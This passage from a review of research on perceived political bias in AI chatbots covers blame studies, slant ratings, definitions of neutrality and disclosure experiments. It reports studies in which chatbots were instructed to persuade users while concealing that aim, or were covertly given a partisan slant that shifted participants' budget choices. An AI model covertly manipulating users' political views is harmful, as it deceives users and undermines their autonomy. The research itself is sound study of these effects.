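| To blame | 82 | 68 | 36 |
| Could foresee it | 62 | 61 | 25 |

People considered the developer a major cause in both stories, even though it took no part in the hacking and did not want it. They thought the developer that had ignored its tests was better able to foresee the harm, but they did not blame it more than the developer that had failed to check. The stories also differ in what the user did, so they don't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge. Even so, ignorance seems to be a weak defence when people think a company should have checked.

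An AI company could easily be in either position. If it measured a political lean before release and did nothing, it would resemble the developer in the first story, and also Knobe's chairman. If it never measured the lean, it would resemble the developer in the second story. Users would probably judge a slanted answer less severely than a bank robbery, because the losses are much harder to see.

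Mentioning the developer also lowered the user's causal rating. When Brown had only asked for money, his rating fell from 51 in the earlier experiment to 38, even though the new version added that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly. In the final experiment, Carro and Lagnado left out the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's rating fell to 25. These comparisons are rough because the samples were separate, but they suggest that judgments depend on how many possible culprits a story names. People may spread responsibility more widely after reading a news report that describes ChatGPT's search tool, its sources and its model than after seeing a screenshot of the answer.

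These ratings also show why blame is a poor measure of suspicion, since people may blame a company heavily only because they think it should have tested its product. To find out who believes the bias was deliberate, researchers have to ask separately about the company's aims.

### Where the blame goes if a machine cannot take it

A court cannot order a chatbot to pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the AI's share of the blame when people learn this. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases of accidental harm: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offered it), then did so again after learning that the AI could not legally bear any fault.

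In the first round, 36% of jurors who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors blamed the AI more often in the two cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and gave the company none, saying it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 20% for leaking the manuscript, and presumably gave most of the rest to humans, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Jurors who thought that the AI they used in daily life could plan or feel gave the AI in the cases only slightly more fault, and this could easily be due to chance.

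Three jurors who began with the same division of fault in the manuscript case show what could happen next.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror after the AI's removal | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In the first revision, the company takes on all of the machine's fault. In the next, everyone's share grows in proportion, according to this formula:

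new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

For example, the user's 35% becomes 35 ÷ 85, or about 41%. The remaining juror went further, reducing the company's share and giving more to the victim and the user.

How often jurors shifted blame away from the company depends on how the AI's fault should have been redistributed. If the company should have taken on all of it, jurors shifted some to the victim or user in 73% of the 97 cases in which they had blamed the AI. If each remaining party's share should have grown in proportion, the figure is 27%. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors favoured the company, because the 73% also includes jurors who kept the remaining parties' shares in the same ratio. Some jurors did hold the company responsible for its product. One wrote that if a machine could not be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

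The jurors' decisions fitted the path model fairly well. When two parties both caused harm by accident, the one with more obligation or ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. If a chatbot gave a slanted answer, this pattern would probably count against the developer, which can test the chatbot thousands of times before release, while a user sees one reply.

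But the user can also help prevent harm by checking the answer. In politics, the person who asks the question is often the one it misleads. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants already blamed that person. If people come to think that a chatbot cannot be at fault, some may decide that a voter who believed it should have known better.

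## People's ratings of political slant and their preference for neutral answers

In the experiments on blame, researchers told participants that an algorithm had discriminated, so participants only had to judge why and who was responsible. Someone reading a chatbot's answer about gun control first has to decide whether it is slanted. Two large American studies collected such judgments from the public, and the Washington Post ran a simpler test with a reporter as the judge. All three found that most chatbots lean left. Their results differ on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and on what a neutral answer would look like.

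### Asking readers which way an answer leans

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall wanted to measure perceived slant, the political lean that readers see in an answer, whatever its cause. Hall argues in Free Systems that nobody can define an objectively unbiased answer to a question about contested values, but researchers can find out which of two answers people think is more slanted.

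In 2025, researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) reports that one question asked whether the country should impose more tariffs or not, and another whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay the same. Both questions name the alternatives, so their wording is less likely to push a model to one side.

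The researchers then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments, or 18 per person. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased, or neither was, and then which way the bias went.

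When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave an answer favoring abolition, partly on the grounds that execution is irreversible. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. They saw an Amazon model's answer to the same question as fairly right-leaning, so the method can detect a lean in either direction.

In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), people rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a perceived slant about four times that of Google's. Models from Musk's company xAI came second. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

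OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, where a negative number means a lean towards the Democrats. People saw a left lean on 27 of the 30 topics and no lean on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, mainly because people saw no slant on 21 topics. They saw a left lean on six and a right lean on three. A model can also average near zero by leaning hard in both directions, which matters for Grok, discussed below.

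Republicans and Democrats agreed more than one might expect. On 18 of the 30 questions, both thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left lean in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, but Republicans thought the lean was stronger. Hall describes a second run, on models released by late summer 2025, in which Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five major models. In every model, Republicans again saw a stronger left lean than Democrats did.

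Participants presumably knew that AI had written the answers, so a shared belief that AI is left-wing could explain some of this agreement. But that belief can't explain why they saw so little slant in Google's answers, since they didn't know which answers were Google's.

The ratings also apply only to answers that a chatbot gives when it has no information about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shift towards the asker's politics, so a conservative who has told ChatGPT her views may see less slant than these participants did.

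### An instruction to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a simple remedy, instructing the model to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides" more often. On the death penalty, a Google model's answer gave strong arguments for both positions and concluded that Americans had not reached a consensus.

People saw less of a left lean in the new answers, and the change was largest among Republicans. They also thought the answers were better, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model, though the researchers describe the increase in Republicans' interest as modest.

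The models could follow the instruction but could not judge slant the way the participants did. This is a problem for companies that use AI models to grade the neutrality of their own products.

A neutral tone has drawbacks too. Hall warns that readers may see an accurate answer as slanted and a misleading one as neutral, and that declining to take sides can favour the status quo. When asked in February 2024 whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini did not choose. Few people would want that kind of neutrality, which is why the study used questions that depend mostly on values.

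In the second run, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people had scored as unslanted. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party did, but Hall concludes that Americans, on the whole, don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics.

That conclusion may be too generous, because people rated the answers' slant as well as their quality. They may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it. A committed supporter of gun control, for example, may see an argument for it as common sense. To check for this, researchers need to know which side an answer takes before anyone rates it.

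### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues did this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (May 2026) and also proposed a different definition of neutrality. In their view, the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, so a neutral answer is one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally.

For a question x and a possible answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the average approval among people on one side of the issue, and s₂(x, y) the average among people on the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The neutral answer, y*, is then:

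y* = the answer y on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose a chatbot could give only five answers to a question about gun control. The numbers here are invented.

| Possible answer | Approval among gun-rights supporters | Approval among gun-control supporters | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for gun control | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Gives both sides but favours gun control | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
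| Gives both sides equally | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Argues for gun rights | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | No |

Declining to answer has the smallest gap, but both groups would prefer the answer that presents both sides equally, so the refusal is not on the frontier. The two-sided answer has the smallest gap among those remaining, so it is the neutral one. The refusal might also have passed a test based only on slant ratings.

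The definition doesn't require an answer to be true. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push chatbots towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. They limited the study to disputes over values. For example, they asked about a carbon tax, not about whether the climate is changing.

The study used ten questions on each of 20 issues, almost all from posts on the discussion site Reddit. The questions ranged from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. One person, for instance, asked why affirmative action isn't racist. Five chatbots answered all 200 questions in their usual way. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and reached no verdict. In total there were 1,600 answers, each about 150 words or less.

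The 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", giving 208,152 ratings in total. In the table, an average of 0.50 means that people neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement, and 0.75 means that they agreed.

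| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

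Liberals liked four of the five chatbots more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT. The balanced answer nearly closed that gap, scoring 0.08 higher than GPT's usual answer among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. It met the study's definition of neutral on 12 of the 20 issues. Its score of 0.68 was still below "agree", so people accepted the balanced answers but weren't enthusiastic about them.

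These results complicate Hall's conclusion. People on both sides liked an argument for their own position slightly more than the balanced answer, by about 0.06. They also found the two about equally fair, as agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer. So some people who say they prefer unslanted answers probably mean answers that agree with them.

On average, people only weakly preferred answers that took their own side, which should help a company that wants to offer a neutral chatbot. The preference was much stronger on some issues. When the answer gave both sides, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

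Neither study shows which chatbots people would choose to use. Participants read a few short answers to someone else's question and said what they thought of them. A person who talks to the same chatbot every day might come to value agreement more, or get tired of it.

### What people complained about

Stray and colleagues also asked participants what they had liked or disliked about each answer. Participants strongly disliked about 8% of the answers, and the researchers used language models to sort the comments on those answers into 22 types of complaint. A comment could contain several types.

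The most common complaints about the chatbots' usual answers were that they gave only one side (49%) or oversimplified the issue (43%). In about a quarter of the comments, participants said the chatbot had ignored the user's view or concerns. One participant thought Claude was biased because it had called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend".

Only one category of comments, general distrust of AI, comes close to naming a developer's motive. It appeared in 13% of the comments and includes suspicions about agendas and about who owns the AI, but also complaints about plagiarism and past harms. Since people strongly disliked only 7% of the usual answers, this distrust came up for about 1% of those answers. Another 10% of the comments mentioned motives, but they objected to chatbots accusing other people of bad faith.

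The comments don't show that few people suspect the developers, because participants didn't know which company's chatbot they were judging, and the researchers asked about the answer, not why the chatbot gave it. As in the interviews about AI and news, people can notice a problem without explaining it. The comments do suggest that when people explain in their own words why they dislike an answer, they mostly talk about what it includes and leaves out.

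### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and told them to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then decided whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the results.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
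|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot, Arya, on Christian values and conservative principles, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Yet even Arya gave mostly left-leaning arguments when it took a side, so a chatbot's left lean is poor evidence that the company behind it wanted one.

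Critics objected that the 30-word limit left room for only one argument, so a model had to leave out the other side. One critic reran the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude, then removed the restrictions in two steps. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without the remaining instructions, which included writing at a ninth-grade level. Claude's share fell from 38% in the critic's repeat of the original test to 17% and then 9%.

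The word limit is only part of the explanation, because Gemini gave both sides in 30 words almost every time. GPT-5.5 could presumably have done so too, but it tended to use its 30 words on one side.

The critic also objected to how the Post decided what counts as left and right. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably reject it. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and the Post counted this towards Gemini's balance. The Decoder also argues that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a chatbot could only include them by treating facts or rights as matters of opinion.

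The critic then kept only the questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On these questions, GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side 16% of the time and both sides 81% of the time, while Claude always gave both.

Even so, the lean did not disappear. The Post's categories don't record whether an answer that mentions both sides still favours one. When the critic had two newer AI models score the answers more finely, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left, though the two models placed only about one in ten of GPT-5.5's firmly on the left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that the AI models of 2025 judged slant poorly, but one of the two newer models matched 178 of 180 of the Post's labels in the original categories. Nobody has checked the finer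 scores against ordinary readers' views.

The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users normally see. It reflects which argument the model gave when it had little space, on questions that sometimes made the right-leaning position unattractive. Readers' ratings and the critic's finer scoring both support the milder conclusion that OpenAI's models more often present both sides but tend to favour the left.

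### Why the tests disagree about Grok

A reader who saw only one of these tests could conclude that Grok is the most left-wing chatbot, that it is almost perfectly balanced, or that it sometimes sides with the left and sometimes with the right.

| Test | Version of Grok | What the model had to do | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run described by Free Systems | Available by late summer 2025 | Answer plain questions | Slant that readers saw | Most left-leaning of five major models |
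| Stray and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | Answer Reddit questions, many of them loaded, in 150 words | Approval on each side | 0.60 conservative, 0.61 liberal |
| Washington Post | Grok 4.3 | Answer in 30 words | Positions that a reporter found | 40% left only, 33% right only |

The versions differ, and Grok is the chatbot that Brookings found had changed noticeably as politics in Washington changed, so its lean may really have weakened after 2025. The questions also differ. Many of the Reddit questions argue for one side, and a model that tends to agree with the user, or to argue back, will appear to have a different slant on them than on neutral questions.

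The measures probably matter just as much. Liberals and conservatives gave Grok equally low approval scores on average, but the gap between them varied widely by issue. Liberals liked its answers more on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. These differences nearly cancel out in the average. Grok's usual answer was on the Pareto frontier for only one of the 20 issues, meaning that on the other 19, at least one of the other answers did better with one side and no worse with the other.

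The Post's results fit this pattern fairly well. Grok gave left-only and right-only answers almost equally often, and seldom gave both sides. Someone who asks Grok a single question is more likely to get a one-sided answer than someone who asks Claude or even Arya. Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced" of the six, which is true only if balance means giving about as many left-only answers as right-only ones.

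No one has run the same version of Grok through all three tests, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. Any claim about "Grok's politics" is safest if it gives the version number and lists the topics.

Grok's mixed record also shows how easily people switch between explanations. The Decoder uses the training-data explanation for Grok's frequent left lean, suggesting that it learned from the same data as other chatbots or from their answers. But on transgender rights, Grok gave only a right-leaning position that matches Musk's public views, and The Decoder suspects that someone intervened deliberately. That is plausible, because a break from the model's usual pattern on a topic its owner cares about is better evidence of intent than a general lean.

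### How far the parties agree

Democrats and Republicans mostly saw chatbot answers as leaning in the same direction, but disagreed about how far they leaned. Under the hostile media effect, they would have placed the same answer on opposite sides of neutral, as the pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students did with news about Beirut.

The difference in size could be a weak form of the effect, with Republicans exaggerating a lean against them. Democrats might equally be underestimating a lean in their favour. We can't tell from ratings of slant which group is closer to the truth, because there is no objective zero point.

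Stray and colleagues' balanced answers are a better test of the hostile media effect, because each side got a paragraph of about the same length. Both sides approved of these answers almost equally and strongly disliked only 4% of them, whereas a strong effect should have made both feel unfairly treated. Among the comments on the disliked answers, 45% complained of one-sidedness. This is the hostile media effect, but these complaints amount to only about 2% of all ratings of balanced answers.

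One likely reason for the contrast is that most of the students in the Beirut study were committed to one side of a war, while Stray and colleagues' participants were ordinary Americans judging a range of domestic issues, many of which they may not have cared much about. Most of these Americans took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. The answers also had no company's name on them, and a Republican who distrusts OpenAI might judge the same paragraph more harshly with the ChatGPT logo above it.

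Members of both parties see the left lean, so it is hard to dismiss as a Republican grievance. It appears on 27 of 30 topics, which is too consistent to be a chance error, but the ratings can't show whether the companies wanted it. A developer who ordered a left lean and one who never looked for it could receive the same score. Participants also didn't know which companies they were judging, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that their purpose was to "not assess the motivations of AI companies".

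The neutrality instruction doesn't settle the matter either. If adding one instruction reduces the lean, a company that leaves it out could have done better, and people who think it had a duty to try may reasonably blame it. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) features Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, in connection with the Post's test. Budak points to companies' decisions as a source of the values in their systems, but those decisions need not have been political. A Democrat and a Republican could give a ChatGPT answer the same slant score, even if the Democrat attributed the slant to the internet and the Republican attributed it to OpenAI's politics. Their agreement on the score would give neither of them a reason to change their mind about the cause.

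## Experiments that tell users where the bias comes from

People who agree that an answer leans left may disagree about why. Some researchers have therefore given people a reason and measured how they responded. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had the chatbot try to change their minds.

The experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 participants. Each believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each participant discussed one of these claims with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

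### Four introductions to the same chatbot

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of four introductions.

| What participants read first | Cause of bias it suggests | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | – |
| AI systems may have some bias, which companies try to reduce | None in particular | Not significant |
| ChatGPT's training data is skewed towards the other party | Training data | 23% |
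| The same, plus facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph | Training data, and possibly Altman's politics | 28% |

The last two messages depended on the participant's party. Republicans read that the data contained a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites. Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites. In the message about Altman, Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw him pictured with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump at the White House. The claims about Altman were true and the photographs were real.

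Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken claim from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by 1.20 points among people who had read nothing and by 0.86 among those who had read about Altman:

loss of persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 28%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%. Among those who read only about the data, agreement fell by 0.93 points. ChatGPT therefore remained quite persuasive even to people who had just read that it was biased against them. But the share of people who dropped the claim entirely or switched to the economists' view fell from 34.4% without a message to 22.1% with the one about Altman.

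That message had smaller effects on other attitudes. Participants rated ChatGPT's arguments as less persuasive (by 0.31 standard deviations) and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions (0.20). Their general trust in chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations. People seem to have applied the warning mainly to the conversation they were having.

DiGiuseppe and Robison had another model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which person was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. People who had read about Altman wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. They were apparently looking for weaknesses in ChatGPT's case. That is a reasonable way to treat a source you think is biased, but here it made them less likely to give up a claim that economists reject.

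The loss of persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not significant (p = 0.40). Without a message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. After either message about skewed data, this difference was no longer significant, because the belief had become more common in both parties.

Democrats readily accepted that ChatGPT's data leaned right, even though Ceron and colleagues had found that the training data they could inspect leaned left. A paragraph from a researcher can evidently change many people's ideas about where a chatbot's politics come from. After the experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that research on the direction of these biases was still inconclusive.

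### Skewed data or a partisan boss

In the researchers' statistical model, the message about Altman did 0.07 points more damage on the five-point scale than the one about data alone, a difference smaller than the standard error of either estimate. The message about data did about four-fifths as much damage as the one about Altman, though skewed training text need not reflect anyone's wishes. If people mainly cared whether anyone wanted the bias, the difference should have been much larger.

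This doesn't show that motive is unimportant, because participants never read that anyone had biased ChatGPT on purpose. The facts about Altman gave him only an apparent motive. In the same message, Republicans read that ChatGPT might "inadvertently" reflect progressive ideas, and Democrats read that it might "unknowingly" perpetuate conservative biases. Anyone who took those words literally would have concluded that the bias came from the training data.

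A suspicious reader could equally have concluded that OpenAI deliberately chose skewed data, even without reading about Altman. The researchers asked participants which way ChatGPT leaned but not why, so we don't know how many drew either conclusion.

Even the small difference between the two messages may not be due to the mention of Altman. Republicans who read only about the data also read that these systems "are designed to be neutral". The version with Altman left this out and described the effect of the data more firmly.

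It is also hard to tell how much the training-data explanation itself mattered. The general warning about bias made no significant difference and the message about skewed data did, but the second message also told people that the bias was against their party. The direction of the bias probably matters more than its cause, because someone who thinks a chatbot favours her opponents has a reason to doubt its arguments whether the bias came from the internet or from the head of the company. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group who were told that ChatGPT was biased against their party but not why.

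In the experiment where people saw more prejudice in an algorithm made by a sexist company, participants rated the algorithm's motive and their own outrage. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured how far an argument changed people's beliefs, so the two results may not conflict, though they seem to. A Republican might well think worse of OpenAI after reading about Altman's donations and still find ChatGPT's argument about trade deficits just as convincing.

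### Publishing the chatbot's instructions

In that study, the researchers had instructed ChatGPT to persuade, but none of the introductions mentioned this aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested what happens when people learn of such an aim beforehand.

In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Everyone read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. In every conversation, the chatbot was instructed to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent label stating that they were talking to an AI. A third saw the label, a warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", its instructions word for word, and a statement that it was supposed to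 conceal its goal.

| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Stating the aim halved the chatbot's influence. The AI label made almost no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. A disclosure has to tell people something they don't already know. The statement "our model learned from internet text" may be new to more people than experts would expect, since most Americans in the Searchlight survey did not know how chatbots learn to write.

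Participants who had read the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative (0.62 points) and mentally argued against it more (0.49), but they were not significantly angrier. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties (about a third of a point each). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect depended on whether people had supported the policy beforehand. People may therefore object to a hidden aim even when they share it. The side-effect experiments, by contrast, suggest that people see intent mainly in outcomes they dislike.

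This experiment differs too much from the American study for the larger loss here (50% against 28%) to show that intent does a chatbot more harm than skewed data does. The two took place in different countries and used different models and topics, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. Their notice also combined an aim, a method and an order to conceal the aim. The order may have caused much of the loss, because people tend to resent secrecy even when they don't mind persuasion.

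The persuasive aim also belonged to a campaign, and the notice contained no accusation against the company that built the model. No one read instructions without a persuasive aim. The study therefore shows that publishing an incriminating system prompt makes people resist, but it doesn't show that publishing an innocent one would reassure them.

### Noticing a lean without a warning

Most users of a biased chatbot get no warning and have to notice the bias themselves. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them that it might be biased. The researchers had created the bias with instructions to the model, so a participant who explained it as deliberate design would have been correct.

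In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing a budget and discussed their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

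Afterwards, 54% of those who had used a biased version said it was probably or definitely biased, with no difference between the parties. Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people, as Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of those who noticed it and those who missed it. People who said they knew more about AI than the general public seemed slightly less affected, but the evidence is weak, because the effect was clear only among Democrats on the conservative topics and two results in the budget task were marginal.

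Neither finding is strong evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the bias or who knew about AI, and they warn that the study may have been too small to detect a benefit from noticing. People may also have noticed the bias because their version of the chatbot was especially forceful, which would hide any protection noticing gave them.

Still, the results contrast with those of the American persuasion experiment. A warning before the conversation reduced ChatGPT's influence, while people who spotted the bias themselves were apparently influenced as much as anyone. Timing could explain the difference, because someone who reads a warning can question every argument from the start, while someone who notices the bias halfway through, or only when asked in a survey, may already have accepted several. Participants who got the warning were also told that the bias was against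 their own party, whereas many of Fisher and colleagues' participants had a chatbot that shared their politics.

### Telling users which sources a chatbot relies on

A company can disclose a likely cause of bias without calling it bias. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots, one limited to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, and instructed each to reflect the matching ideology. Participants saw a list of example outlets for each, such as Mother Jones or Breitbart, and coloured badges marked the political leaning of every source cited. Most participants correctly perceived which way each chatbot leaned.

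In the first of two studies, 412 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, then checked some with each chatbot. When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by an average of 0.93 points, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. The chatbot's politics had little effect on these changes. The main exception was that, for true headlines far from the participant's own politics, a chatbot that also seemed politically distant raised trust less than a more moderate one did.

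Participants also believed the chatbots' incorrect answers. Trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when the chatbot called it false. People accepted a chatbot's mistakes even when they knew it relied on partisan outlets.

Bias mattered little here and much more in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, perhaps because headlines are easier to check than economic policies and the chatbots gave a clear verdict with at least three sources, often including a fact-checking site. People may also respond less to a list of outlets than to a paragraph warning that a system works against their party. But every participant saw the lists, so He and colleagues could not measure how much the disclosure itself reduced trust.

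Sources may also reassure people less when a question has no factual answer. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants judged the same chatbot answers with and without various kinds of explanation. Showing the sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources for subjective questions. A voter might therefore value citations in an answer about when polls close but ignore them in one about whether rent control is fair.

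Being open about sources also lets people choose a chatbot that agrees with them. In He and colleagues' second study, 293 people chose a chatbot, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* found, in three experiments with 513 people, that users accept and rely on AI more when they think its bias matches their politics. A company that admits its chatbot leans one way may therefore gain trust from users who share that lean but lose it among those on the other side.

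### Showing people the training data

A company could let users look at the training data instead of describing it to them. S. Shyam Sundar, who ran the early studies of whether people respond to a computer or its programmer, has tested this with Cheng Chen. Their experiments used a mock system that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. The system's bias was racial, so the results may not carry over to political bias in a chatbot.

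In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang showed people sample photographs that the system had supposedly learned from. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a system trained on them could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. Across three experiments with 769 people, most participants did not notice a problem. They generally saw bias only when the system performed badly, for instance when it read white faces correctly and Black faces incorrectly.

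According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Black participants were more likely to notice the skew, but often only when Black people represented the unhappy emotions. If the same is true of politics, Republicans looking through a sample of training text would mostly spot the left-leaning documents, and Democrats the right-leaning ones.

Most people, then, are unlikely to work out that the bias comes from the training data just by looking at that data. A summary might help more than raw examples. Chen and Sundar cite earlier work by Anik and Bunt in which showing users the demographics of the training data helped them identify biases.

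Good data can also lead people to trust a system before they see it work. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people faces that volunteers had supposedly labelled as happy or sad. Half the participants saw only correct labels, and the rest saw labels that were wrong half the time. Participants rated the credibility of the data and then saw either no results, accurate results for every face, or results that were right for both white faces and wrong for both Black ones. The table shows how much they trusted the system's competence, on a scale from 1 to 7.

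| Results they saw | Found the data less credible | Medium | Found the data more credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Accurate for everyone | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Wrong for Black faces | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Credible data made a large difference when people had seen no results, but almost none once they had seen the system make just two mistakes on Black faces. Similarly, a single screenshot of a slanted answer may cancel the benefit a company gets from publishing details of its training data.

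People who found the data credible not only had more trust in the system's competence but were also more willing to act on its judgments, even after they had seen the biased results. Chen and Sundar worry that openness about data could lead people to rely on a system that is visibly failing.

Information about the people who label the data has a similar effect. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports that signs of racial diversity, in the data or among the labellers, were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. If a company announced that equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans had rated its chatbot's answers, users might likewise expect the answers to be more neutral, whether or not they were.

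### Blaming the data after a mistake

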